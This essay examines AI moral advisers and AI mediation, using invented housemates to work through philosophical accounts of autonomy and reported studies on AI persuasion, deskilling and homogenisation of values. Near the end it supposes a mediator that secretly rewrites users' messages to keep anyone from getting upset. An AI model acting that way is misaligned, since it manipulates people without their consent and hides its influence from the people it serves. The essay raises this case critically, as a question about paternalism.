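Immanuel Kant thought that people are free when they obey a law that their own reason gives them. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) he called this autonomy and contrasted it with heteronomy, in which the rule comes from somewhere else, such as a wish to fit in. Ben would have to ask whether he could will that everyone act on his principle. Kant thought every rational person who asked this would get the same answer, so autonomy, for him, didn't allow people to make up rules to suit themselves.

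John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) for more variety in how people live, because people differ and society learns which ways of life are good through "experiments in living". Someone who follows a custom only because it is the custom gets no practice in choosing, and Mill thought our moral powers, like our muscles, improve only with use. On his view, Ben must use his own judgment to arrive at a rule, even if he could get a good one without it.

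More recent accounts look at how people regard their own motives. In 1971 Harry Frankfurt pointed out that someone can want a cigarette and also want to be rid of that desire. On his view, people act of their own free will when they act on a desire that they want to act on. This fits Amina's case better than Kant's account does. Kant would call it heteronomy to obey a rule only because God commands it. Amina didn't write the rule about pork, but she has thought about it and wants to be someone who keeps it.

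But a clever manipulator could get a person to endorse a rule as well as adopt it. John Christman therefore adds a historical condition, roughly that the person would not reject how they came to hold the value if they knew about it. An AI assistant would meet this condition only if Ben could later read the whole conversation and the assistant's instructions without feeling tricked.

### An adviser that applies the user's values

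In *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The "Ideal Observer" Meets Artificial Intelligence*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) proposed the artificial moral adviser that Liu and colleagues criticised for assuming stable values. They start with small ways people fall short of their own standards. For example, you want to recycle a cup but fail because you don't know what it is made of or where the contents of the bin will go.

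Their adviser would collect the relevant facts, sort them by the moral criteria the user gave it, and rank the options by how well they met those criteria. It could tell Ben that a winemaker had used fish bladders to clear a wine. If a user had no definite principles, it could ask what they thought was right in different situations and work out rules from the answers. The user could also choose a version that, say, Catholic experts had set up. The adviser could take account of other people's values too, so Eva's might warn her in the shop that a stock cube contained pork fat.

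This design is modelled on an imaginary "ideal observer" that the philosopher Roderick Firth described in 1952. Firth's observer knows all the non-moral facts, can picture them all at once, and is impartial, unemotional and consistent. Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser differs in taking its principles from the user, so all its advice has the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this".

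In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara and Deckers (2019) object that this leaves the user too little to do. Once Ben has entered his values, he only has to accept or reject each recommendation. He doesn't need to understand how it follows from his values, so if the software stopped working, he might make no better decisions than he did before using it. The software also doesn't encourage him to question his values.

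Giubilini and Savulescu reply that the advice will sometimes surprise people, which can make them think. If users ask for strictly utilitarian advice and the program recommends giving half their income to charity, they might decide to give a third, or conclude that they aren't utilitarians after all. Liu and colleagues add that users can ignore the advice or get a second opinion. But the reply works only when users notice that they disagree. If the advice is roughly what they expected, they will probably follow it without thinking.

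A user may also have terrible values, so Giubilini and Savulescu would have a panel of experts install "moral filters", which might stop the adviser from ever recommending killing or stealing. But even mild filters can cause trouble. Liu and colleagues note that a ban on racial discrimination could conflict with a user's wish to support minority-owned businesses. Giubilini and Savulescu also hope the adviser could lead people towards more objective moral codes and perhaps even become a "persuader", at which point it would no longer be applying Ben's values.

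A related proposal is to use AI to predict what people would judge right if they were informed, clear-headed and unbiased. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, describe a surgeon who was woken at three in the morning and had a few minutes to decide which patient would get a kidney. They suggest training an AI on people's moral judgments, using features that people consider morally relevant, to help people apply their own standards. The prediction could be a useful warning. If someone's decision at midnight differs from it, they have a reason to wait until morning. But if they simply adopt the prediction, they haven't made the choice themselves.

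### An assistant that asks questions

Lara and Deckers want the user to do the reasoning. In their design, the user proposes a solution, the assistant looks for weaknesses in it, and the user makes the final decision. The assistant has no built-in list of values.

Suppose Ben says that eating meat is wrong because it is unnatural. An AI assistant could point out that humans have eaten meat for a very long time, and ask what he means by "natural". It could ask whether he also objects to antibiotics, which his argument seems to rule out too. It could describe what philosophers have said on the subject and tell him where his view departs from common sense. If it knew he had slept only four hours, it might suggest coming back to the question tomorrow. Once he had decided, it could help him act on the decision, for example by finding recipes.

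Simple versions of this already exist. Lara and Deckers describe a teaching program about Dax Cowart, a real patient who suffered terrible burns and asked his doctors to stop treating him. Users watch interviews with Cowart, his mother, his doctor and his lawyer. From time to time the program asks whether the doctors should let him die, then presents another perspective that might change the user's mind. In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara later developed the idea into "SocrAI", a chatbot that continually questions its user.

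In *AI Moral Enhancement*, Volkman and Gabriels (2023) doubt that neutral questioning can teach people much about morality. The real Socrates had opinions and defended them. In their view, an assistant that only checks facts and logic is more like a librarian than a philosopher, and moral judgment requires more than those checks.

The assistant's questions may not be neutral either. Lara and Deckers want it to press users for an ultimate criterion that makes their judgments coherent, but a value pluralist like Berlin would deny needing one. In the same paper, they argue that "it is good to be consistent" is itself a value judgment, since a person who rejects it makes no logical mistake.

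Lara and Deckers could answer that some minimum commitment is unavoidable, and that almost everyone who asks for help wants to avoid contradicting themselves. Volkman and Gabriels accept that a commitment to being consistent and well informed is small but can still help people improve. This seems right as long as the assistant only points out inconsistencies. If Ben wants to keep two principles that sometimes conflict, the assistant should let him.

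### Several advisers with different outlooks

Volkman and Gabriels propose a collection of AI "mentors", each trained in a particular tradition. The mentors, who might include a virtual Epictetus, a virtual Confucius and some modern philosophers, would debate with the user and each other. The transcript would be like a book that keeps growing, with the user as co-author and editor. Developers could add one mentor at a time, and Volkman and Gabriels think the technology may already be good enough. They mention a version of GPT-3 trained on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Experts on Dennett often mistook its prose for his.

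Ben could ask whether he should wash a pan that Eva has used for bacon. A utilitarian mentor might say that washing it harms no pig and keeps the peace. A Confucian mentor might ask what he owes the people he lives with. An animal-rights theorist might ask whether he would calmly scrub the pan if he thought the meat had come from a person. Unlike a neutral questioner, each would defend a view that Ben could argue against.

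One objection is that competing mentors make it harder to decide. Volkman and Gabriels accept this and say that a philosopher's proper job is to make things harder, because people get better at moral thinking by struggling with it. That is a good answer for someone who has time to think, but less so for someone who has to decide soon. Ben could also go from mentor to mentor until he found one who agreed with him.

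The mentors may also differ less than they seem to. On the Habermolt website, AI delegates for different people wrote suspiciously similar opinions, and AI mentors based on Confucius and Epictetus might too if they ran on the same language model. It would help to apply Rapoport's test by having followers of each tradition judge its mentor's answers.

### Testing Ben's rule

All three designs could use a method that John Rawls named reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). You start with your considered judgments about particular cases, the ones you make when calm and informed, and look for principles that explain them. If a principle clashes with a judgment, you revise one or the other, and continue until they fit. The result is a narrow equilibrium if you worked only within your own outlook, and a wide one if you also considered rival outlooks and the arguments for them. *Implementing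 a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes an adviser that combines several language models and is based on a model of this process.

Suppose Ben's rule is "never eat animal products" because he doesn't want animals to suffer. The rule forbids honey, but whether his reason also rules it out depends on whether bees can suffer and how beekeepers treat them. An assistant could tell him that the evidence about bees' feelings is suggestive but unsettled, and that some keepers take the honey and feed the bees sugar syrup instead. It could then ask about almonds, because growers in California bring in huge numbers of hives to pollinate their trees. If Ben objects to commercial beekeeping, he may have to give up almond milk too. He could avoid both, or decide that the harm to bees is too uncertain to count. He could also give up only honey because a simple rule is easier to keep,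 as long as he realises that this reason has nothing to do with bees.

Next, a colleague gives Ben a box of milk chocolates. He didn't pay for them and throwing them away wouldn't help any cow, so he is inclined to eat them. But the same argument applies to leftover meat that would otherwise be thrown away, and he refuses to eat that. The assistant should show him the two judgments side by side. He could start eating leftovers, give the chocolates away, or look for a relevant difference between milk and meat. Suppose he gives them away because he thinks it is wrong to benefit from an animal's suffering even when the harm is already done. His rule now rests on a principle against causing suffering and another against benefiting from it.

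Then he visits his grandmother, who is 86 and has made the chicken soup he loved as a child. Under both principles, he should refuse it. Yet he thinks, on reflection, that it would be wrong to hurt her over one bowl of soup. The assistant can still help by asking whether she knows that he is vegan, whether she would enjoy cooking something else with him, and whether he would make the same exception for his boss. It could also widen the equilibrium by explaining the Confucian case for honouring one's elders, and the argument of animal-rights philosophers such as Tom Regan that we may not use animals merely as a means to our own ends.

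Suppose Ben has thought about all this and is still torn between "I eat what my grandmother cooks, but no other animal products" and "I never eat animals, and I'll explain why to her as kindly as I can". Both rules are coherent. He has the facts, and either rule would fit the rest of his beliefs once he had adjusted his principles. He still has to decide how much his grandmother's feelings matter compared with the chicken, and the assistant should leave that choice to him. It can offer to write down his decision and his reasons.

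The philosopher Richard Brandt complained that reflective equilibrium may only reshuffle our prejudices, since people can make bad judgments fit together as neatly as good ones. An assistant also influences the result by choosing the order of the cases. If it had started with the soup, Ben might have got used to making exceptions and kept the chocolates. As with the values cards, the assistant could repeat the exercise some weeks later, with the cases in a different order.

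### When the reasons run out

Ben's decision about the soup may be what Ruth Chang calls a hard choice, one between options that are "on a par", like the legal and musical careers in Raz's example. If so, more thought about the reasons he already has won't settle it. On Chang's view, he can then drift, picking an option without really standing behind it, or he can commit. If he commits to being a grandson who eats what he is given, he creates a new reason for himself.

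On Chang's view, people can't justify whatever they like this way, because a commitment can create such a reason only when their existing reasons don't settle the choice. Ben couldn't make it right to steal the soup by committing to being a thief.

Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, asks what an AI can contribute. If Ben only wants to drift, an AI can help him no more than a coin toss could. If he wants to commit, a conversation with a chatbot might lead him to a reason of his own, or he might adopt one he finds in the chatbot's text. Villiger gives the example of someone torn between becoming a doctor and a philosopher, who realises while talking to a chatbot that they want to be a person who takes responsibility for others.

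Villiger thinks a person who adopts a reason from a chatbot can still be the author of the choice, because a reason becomes yours when you recognise it as a reason and endorse it, wherever you found it. But he agrees that it would be wrong to ask ChatGPT what to do and simply commit to the answer. People also take reasons from novels and grandparents, but a chatbot can produce a persuasive reason for either option in seconds, so Ben should ask for reasons on both sides before he adopts one. Villiger also makes the generous assumptions that the AI has no biases and that the user can roughly judge its accuracy.

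Villiger identifies another danger with systems that learn from what people do. If tennis and football are on a par for you and you commit to tennis, you will keep choosing tennis, just as you would if you had always preferred it. A system that watched you couldn't distinguish these cases, so it might present an open choice as if your preferences had already settled it. Villiger suggests that developers train systems to flag possible hard choices, for example when the options serve different kinds of value and neither is clearly better.

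People can't know what it is like to live by some rules until they have tried. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls such choices transformative, and her best-known example is becoming a parent. The experience may also change what you care about. Villiger argues that AI can't solve this problem by collecting other people's reports, because there is no common scale for converting the value an experience had for them into the value it would have for you. But an AI could help Clara with one of Mill's experiments, such as living as a vegan for a month and keeping notes, though a month would tell her little about doing it for life. This approach doesn't work for choices that can't be reversed, such as becoming a parent.

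### Holding people to rules they set earlier

Suppose Ben decides to give up meat, then walks past a kebab shop at one in the morning. An app that gives moral advice probably won't help much against temptation, as Media Evolution's *On AI Moral Advisors for Sustainability* concedes. Ben could instead bind himself in advance, as Ulysses did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens safely. He might have an assistant block late-night meat orders on his phone, or give £20 of his to charity whenever he broke the rule.

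Some evidence suggests that self-binding works, though few people want it. In a trial that Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman published in 2010, some smokers in the Philippines were offered an account in which they could deposit money and lose it if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11 per cent accepted, but smokers who were offered the account were about 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who were not, and the difference remained after a year.

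The harder problem is telling a lapse from a change of mind. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals who will one day inherit a large estate. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants, and he can revoke it only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise not to consent, even if he later asks her to. In middle age, he asks her to consent. She has to decide whether she owes loyalty to the young man she promised or to her middle-aged husband. An AI that enforced Ben's rule could face the same question.

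Ben could answer part of it in advance by deciding how he may change the rule. For example, he might let himself drop it at any time on three days' notice, during which the assistant would show him what he wrote when he adopted it. Three days is long enough for a craving for a kebab to pass, but a real change of view should last. The delay would need exceptions, such as when a doctor prescribes a medicine that contains gelatine. The assistant should also ask what has changed. Ben is reconsidering the rule if he has learned something new about animals or has come to value something else more, but probably not if he is just hungry.

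After the delay, the assistant has no good reason to hold Ben to the rule. In 1959 the philosopher Marcus Singer argued that people can't owe duties to themselves, because whoever is owed a duty can cancel it, and a duty you can cancel whenever you like doesn't bind you. Even if Singer was wrong, Ben doesn't owe it to anyone else to keep a private rule. But if he has promised Amina that he'll keep meat out of her pan, only she can release him.

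### Do people trust AI moral advice?

People seem to like an AI's moral reasoning more when they don't know it came from an AI. In *Attributions Toward Artificial Agents in a Modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Eyal Aharoni and colleagues asked 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations by humans and by GPT-4 without telling them which were which. Participants rated GPT-4 higher on almost every measure, including trustworthiness. Danica Dillion, Kurt Gray and colleagues reported in 2025 that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice slightly above that of The Ethicist, a New York Times advice column.

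In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors* (2025), however, Simon Myers and Jim Everett found that people trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones across four studies with 2,604 participants. Participants were particularly wary of utilitarian advice, whether it came from a human or an AI. Even when they agreed with an AI's decision, they expected to disagree with the AI more often in future than with a human.

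These ratings measure how people perceive the advice, not whether it is good. The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks that nobody should rely on a machine's moral advice. According to Media Evolution's essay, he argues that we should follow moral advice only from someone with moral authority, which requires wisdom, compassion and trustworthiness, and that we recognise these qualities through a person's face, voice and body language. The essay replies that we often judge an author to be wise from a book alone. It also gives the hypothetical example of Henry, a man too shy to speak with any authority, whose family rightly follow his advice because he has good judgment. On this view, we should look for relevant experience and freedom from bias in an adviser. A language model has read about many people's experiences but has not lived through them.

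### Does the advice improve a person's reasoning or replace it?

Philosophers call the loss of moral skills through lack of practice moral deskilling, a term that comes largely from Shannon Vallor. Mill compared moral abilities to muscles, which strengthen with use, and the worry is that they also weaken without it. If an adviser always tells Ben what his values require, he may gradually lose the ability to work it out himself. *Limitations of Computational Morality* cites a similar point from the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who says it is easier to use AI to act as if you had a special form of intelligence than to become more intelligent through it.

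Long-term evidence on moral skills is scarce, so the best clues come from other subjects. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practising maths. Some used an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some used a version that gave hints prepared with teachers instead of answers, and some had no AI. During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than those with no AI, and students with the hints scored 127 per cent higher. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI. The hints largely prevented this loss.

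Experts may lose skills too. A 2025 study found that after doctors at four Polish clinics started using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies, their detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study wasn't randomised, so something else may have contributed to the fall.

The maths result favours Lara and Deckers's assistant over one that gives recommendations. But the hints protected students from a loss without clearly improving their exam results, and moral skill is harder to score than a maths answer, which teachers can mark right or wrong. Volkman and Gabriels would judge users as we judge philosophy students, by the clarity, cogency, depth and sensitivity of what they say. They accept that only experiments can show whether AI mentors help.

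Knowing what is right may also do little to make people act on it. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) argues that moral advice improves people's motivation by inspiring them to act well, not by merely telling them what to do. Ben might learn more from a story about someone who told their grandmother the truth and stayed close to her than from a ranking of his options.

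A direct test would randomly assign people to an AI adviser, a Socratic AI assistant, a set of AI mentors or no AI for several months, then take the AI away and give everyone unfamiliar dilemmas. Judges who didn't know each person's group would assess the participants' reasons. The researchers should also check whether participants kept to the rules they had chosen, because someone could learn to argue well for a rule without following it.

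## Does AI mediation change people's values or make them more alike?

Suppose Ben, a vegan, uses his assistant for a year and ends up with clearer reasons and a slightly different rule for what he eats. His change alone is no cause for concern. But if millions of people consult the same few language models about their diets, families and quarrels, many small changes could lead to homogenisation, in which values, reasons or ways of expressing them become less varied across a population.

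### Moving, moving together and becoming alike

People's values can change without becoming more alike. In this invented example, each housemate rates the importance of tradition from 0 to 10. The spread is the average distance between each housemate's rating and the group's average.

| | Amina | Eva | Dev | Ben | Clara | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 8 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1.6 |
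| Values move | 7 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1.6 |
| They move in the same direction | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1.6 |
| They become less varied | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 0.8 |

Researchers have to measure the average to detect the shared move away from tradition, and the spread to detect the loss of variety. They also have to follow each person to notice that four people have moved when their changes cancel out.

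Whether mediation makes people more alike also depends on which people we compare. The five housemates could settle on halal vegan dinners while the house next door settles on roast pork. Each house would become less varied, but the street as a whole might not. Homogenisation across a population would mean both houses reaching much the same answer, perhaps because they had asked the same model.

### What mediation experiments have measured

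Experiments on mediation have mostly recorded opinions, emotions and settlements. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* measured sellers' emotions and whether they reached a settlement. Tessler and colleagues report that opinions about policies converged in the Habermas Machine trials. Someone could change their mind about a childcare subsidy because they learned what it cost, without any change in their values.

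In the experiment reported in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, 2025), 711 people discussed controversial political topics over several rounds and could move between groups. A language model suggested messages to them. People became less segregated by opinion when the suggestions took account of what other group members thought, but segregation hardly changed when the suggestions built only on the writer's own position. Mixed groups may help preserve differences of opinion, because people meet views they would otherwise avoid. But segregation can also fall because opinions have converged, so we can't tell from this result alone whether opinions became more or less varied.

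The evidence on values themselves comes from studies in which people discussed moral dilemmas with a chatbot. None of the participants had a dispute to settle, so applying the results to mediation is an inference.

### Chatbots that argue from one moral theory

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two chatbots on GPT-4o. One argued from duties (deontology) and the other from consequences (utilitarianism). First, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, each person discussed all 20 with one of the chatbots, chosen at random, and judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged them once more without AI.

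Someone who refuses to harm one person to help many may care a great deal about duties or very little about consequences. To separate these inclinations, half the dilemmas offered a large benefit in return for a harmful act and half offered a small one. A pure utilitarian would reject the harm only when the benefit was small, while someone who cared only about duties would always reject it. In its standard form, the method uses two formulas:

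utilitarian inclination = share of harms rejected when the benefit is small − share rejected when it is large

deontological inclination = share of harms rejected when the benefit is large / (1 − utilitarian inclination)

A person who rejects nine of the ten harms that bring a small benefit and five of the ten that bring a large one has a utilitarian inclination of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Their deontological inclination is 0.5 / (1 − 0.4), or about 0.83.

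Right after the discussions, people who had talked to the duty chatbot were more deontological than the other group (d = 0.90), and people who had talked to the consequences chatbot were more utilitarian (d = 0.98). Here d is the difference between the two groups' averages in standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals differ. Psychologists usually call a d above 0.8 large. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73.

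Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalized the arguments. That may be right, but the participants faced the same 20 dilemmas in every session, and some may have just remembered the answers they reached with the chatbot. New dilemmas in the last session would have better tested whether they had adopted a principle.

A second experiment added a comparison group that used no chatbot. After the dilemmas, 274 Americans rated 11 new policies that their local government might introduce, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination, gun restrictions and the torture of terrorists. Although the chatbots were meant to discuss only the dilemmas, the researchers' statistical model linked the duty chatbot, through the rise in deontological inclination, to lower agreement with 10 of the policies and less willingness to vote for each of the 11. On a seven-point scale, the estimated drop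 in agreement was 0.52 for abortion rights and 0.44 for compulsory vaccination. The consequences chatbot made people more utilitarian but had no such effect on any policy.

The policies that lost support do not all belong to one side of politics. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who focus on duties worry more about approving something wrong than about failing to prevent harm, so they prefer to leave things as they are. People who focus on consequences may still disagree about what those consequences will be. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbots but not people's inclinations, so it is less certain that inclinations affected support for policies than that the chatbots changed inclinations. If inclinations do have this effect, a mediator that always talked about duties could make Clara less willing to accept new kitchen rules, whatever they said.

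The experiments did not test for a loss of variety, but the published standard deviations show no sign of one. Two weeks after the chats, scores within each group were more spread out than at the start. The two chatbots also moved people in different directions, which left the participants as a whole further apart. If everyone had talked to the same chatbot, they would have moved in the same direction.

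### A chatbot that recommends nothing

A mediator isn't supposed to argue for a moral theory, so a chatbot that only helps people think is a closer comparison. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested such a chatbot with 200 American adults. Each participant wrote advice on three dilemmas that real people had posted online. In one, a man had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and the city his partner liked. In another, a 23-year-old who paid half his family's rent and looked after a younger sibling wanted to move out.

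Of the 200 participants, 150 discussed their second dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers instructed the model to act as a "thinking partner" and never to recommend anything or promote any values. The other 50 participants read a fixed text that the same three models had helped to produce. Nobody used AI for the first or last dilemma. After each dilemma, participants answered a different third of Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire.

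The main score was the importance people gave to personal concerns, such as independence and achievement, minus the importance they gave to social ones, such as tradition and caring for others. On the questionnaire's six-point scale, it rose by 0.43 points more with ChatGPT (d = 0.51), 0.38 more with Claude (d = 0.46) and 0.31 more with Gemini (d = 0.37) than among people who read the fixed text. Most of the rise came from power and achievement. People rated concern for others almost as highly as before, but lower relative to their other values. The shift had disappeared by the next dilemma.

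People's values moved in the same direction for a short time, but Rahman and colleagues found no sign that people had come to rank their values more similarly. The advice people wrote was also as varied as before. They borrowed words and ideas from the AI, but mostly from their own conversations with it. Each person's advice resembled their own conversation more closely than someone else's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma.

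Variety did shrink in one respect, the strength of people's priorities. Suppose Amina puts tradition far above independence and Eva puts it slightly above. If Amina's gap narrows, the two become more alike, although both still rank tradition higher. After the last dilemma, the strength of priorities varied less among people who had talked to a chatbot than among those who had read the text, by 39 per cent of the original spread. This is puzzling because it appeared only after the shift towards personal concerns had gone. With 50 people in each group, the study could also have missed a small convergence in the order of their priorities.

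The conversations took about four minutes longer than reading the text, so some of the shift might come from extra time to think. Participants' opinions of the AI did not predict how much they shifted, so a housemate who found a mediator fair and helpful could not conclude from this that it had not changed their values.

Rahman and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment by Teng and colleagues, in which five-minute chats with a chatbot told to change people's moral judgments had effects that lasted two weeks. Neutral chats on other topics had no effect. Perhaps an argument for a position affects people for longer than a change in what they happen to be thinking about.

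Even a brief shift can matter in mediation, because people may make an agreement while it lasts. If Dev accepts the kitchen rules when he is thinking more than usual about his own convenience, he will still have to follow them until June. The mediator could leave a day between the discussion and the decision.

### How strongly can an AI persuade people?

A system whose goal is to persuade can have a much larger effect. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging text messages with a persuader. AI moved them 8.2 points further than ordinary people did, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. The debaters, some of them world champions, had researched the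 issues in advance and could win cash prizes.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost immediately, while the debaters' replies were about 54 words long and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

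In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21p and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7p.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

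In these results, the AI was instructed to persuade people about policies and donations, so they show what a mediator could do if someone misused it or if its instructions favoured one outcome. Short, slow messages would remove its advantage over people but leave it about as persuasive as a trained debater. The housemates would have to check its goal as well as how much it wrote.

Persuasion also doesn't necessarily make people more alike. If every household's mediator favoured the same rule, the households would all move towards it, but rival campaigns could use equally persuasive systems to push people towards opposing views.

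### How varied are the models' own reasons?

If people do drift towards the models they talk to, the variety of the models' answers matters. Researchers often use a model's "values" to mean patterns in the choices and reasons it produces, without necessarily implying that the model cares about anything.

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, collected 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, along with 51,776 judgments by other users. They had language models judge the same dilemmas as many times as people had. They sorted the values in the reasons that users and models gave into 60 categories.

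Nine of the ten values mentioned most often were the same for the models and the people. But the top ten made up 81.6 per cent of the models' mentions and only 35.2 per cent of the people's. Autonomy alone made up 22.3 per cent of the models' mentions and 5.5 per cent of the people's.

To measure variety across all the values, Russo and colleagues used normalised entropy, which runs from 0, when every reason appeals to the same value, to 1, when the reasons are spread evenly. If p is the share of reasons that appeal to a particular value and k is the number of possible values, the formula is:

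normalised entropy = −(sum of p × ln p over all the values) / ln k

Suppose the housemates give ten reasons for their kitchen rules, and there are five possible values. If two reasons appeal to each value, every p is 0.2 and the score is 1. If eight appeal to freedom, one to fairness, one to loyalty and none to the other two values, the calculation is:

−(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) / ln 5 = 0.639 / 1.609 ≈ 0.40

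Values that nobody mentions add nothing to the sum, but they still count towards k. The measure also doesn't depend on which values people mention, so a household that gave eight reasons about God and one each about fairness and loyalty would also score 0.40.

Averaged over the dilemmas, the score was 0.57 for people and 0.46 for the models, a smaller difference than the top-ten figures might suggest. The gap was widest in dilemmas that divided people, which are the ones a mediator is most likely to face. The people were all Reddit users, who are not representative of people in general.

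Different models also resemble each other. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten American and Chinese models 3,000 everyday dilemmas with a choice of actions, each reflecting one of Schwartz's values. The researchers counted how often each model's choices reflected each value and compared the resulting profiles. The correlation between any two models was at least 0.99, where 1 means the profiles rise and fall together perfectly. Between pairs of people, it ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Each person answered only about 110 questions, so some of the variation among people is due to chance, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such a wide range.

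The models' average profile also correlated at 0.99 with the human average. A model can therefore represent the average person very well and still be a poor guide to Amina, or to anyone else whose values are far from the average.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 people who had answered the World Values Survey. Most models formed a tight cluster at or beyond the edge of the range of human answers. Even the country closest to a typical model was further from it than any two countries were from each other. The models most often resembled the rarest of five types of respondent, people who value excitement, power and independence. The answers of 11 of 21 representative models also varied less than those of the people in any country.

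One person who took a survey many times would also vary less than a nation, so that last comparison is less surprising than it sounds. It still matters because one model may advise a large part of a nation. The position of the cluster is harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues found that models rank values much as people do on average but give more extreme scores, which might explain part of the distance.

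Training appears to contribute to the narrowness. Zhang and colleagues compared a model before and after its developers trained it to follow instructions, and found that its answers were more concentrated afterward. But describing the situation in the prompt could still shift the answers, especially on power, excitement and pleasure.

*Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar slant in advice. Across 5,728 dilemmas from Reddit, three models consistently favoured options that offered exploration and growth over those that offered kindness and connection. The paper warns of homogenisation, but it measured the models' choices, not what happened to people who followed them.

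The participants in *Deflecting the Value Compass* became more focused on themselves. Rahman and colleagues think it plausible that this happened because the models are self-focused too, since earlier studies found that models lean towards Western, individualistic values. But the participants cannot simply have copied the values that models report, because models gave low scores to power and achievement in Huang and colleagues' questionnaire, and those values rose most among the participants.

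### How a mediator could make people more alike

One way AI mediation could make people more alike is through a shared model. If Eva's household and a thousand others ask the same system for a kitchen rule, they may all receive the same three suggestions. *Technohybridism* (2026) describes similar effects in writing experiments, where AI ideas made individual stories more creative but more similar to one another, and AI suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards Western styles. Most of this research covers single sessions, and none of these experiments involved a dispute.

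Selection for approval is another way. Suppose one draft in five appeals to personal choice, and the system always picks such a draft if it has one. A mediator that wrote a single draft would give this reason to 20 per cent of households. One that wrote 32 drafts, as the Habermas Machine may do, would give it to 99.9 per cent. The example exaggerates the effect, because that machine's predictions differ from person to person, and a devout household might rank other drafts higher. But a small general bias in the predictions would have more effect as the number of drafts grew.

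Moral translation could also spread a dominant vocabulary. Models sometimes change which moral concerns stand out in a text they edit. If a model keeps rewriting Amina's "God forbids it" as "I need my boundaries respected", and the new version gets better results, she may start to say it herself. Psychologists have found that people who adapt a message for an audience can later come to see its subject the way they described it, so Amina might end up thinking of her duty as a boundary. No mediation experiment has followed anyone long enough to see whether this happens. In Rahman and colleagues' study, how much people borrowed from the chatbot did not explain how far their values moved.

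### Reasons to doubt that it will happen

A conversation with an AI depends partly on the person. The thinking partner gave similar replies to different people, but the advice participants wrote still reflected their own exchanges with it. Amina would bring up halal whether or not the model usually mentioned it. In the Habermas Machine, minority views gained extra weight after the critiques, so it also did more than sum up the majority.

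Developers can also widen the range of values that models express. Russo and colleagues drew sets of values from those people mention when discussing a topic, and told the models to reason from them. This raised the variety of the models' values by 13.1 per cent and brought their judgments closer to the spread of human judgments. A mediator could use the method to suggest reasons that nobody in the kitchen had thought of. But those reasons would come from other people's comments, so the mediator would still need to ask Amina for her own.

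Short-lived effects are only somewhat reassuring, because their influence could still last if people use a mediator often. A shift that fades by the next task cannot accumulate in someone who uses a mediator once a year, but conversations every evening might renew it before it wears off. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise note that the long-term influence of persuasive AI may depend on how often people talk to it.

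People also become more alike without any AI. Housemates pick up each other's habits, and human mediators increased agreement within groups about as much as the Habermas Machine did. To find out what an AI adds, researchers would have to follow many households for months, some with an AI mediator, some with a human one and some with none. They would have to ask everyone for their values and reasons before any mediator wrote anything, and measure how much the answers vary between households as well as within them.

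Amina and her housemates could keep a smaller record by writing down their reasons now and rereading them in June. If all five then gave the same reason for the separate pans, in words none of them had used before, they would have grounds to ask where it came from.

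## When does AI mediation become paternalistic, and who controls it?

Suppose the housemates find that the shared wording came from their mediator, which had been rewriting their messages to keep anyone from getting upset. They might call this paternalistic, and they would want to know who told it to do that.

### What counts as paternalism?

In *Paternalism*, his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin says you treat someone paternalistically if you interfere with their liberty or autonomy, do so without their consent, and do so only because you believe it will benefit them or promote their interests or values. Lying is a clear case of interference, and so is withholding information the person has a right to. One of his examples is a doctor who tells a widow that her husband died instantly, when in fact he had a ghastly death by drowning.

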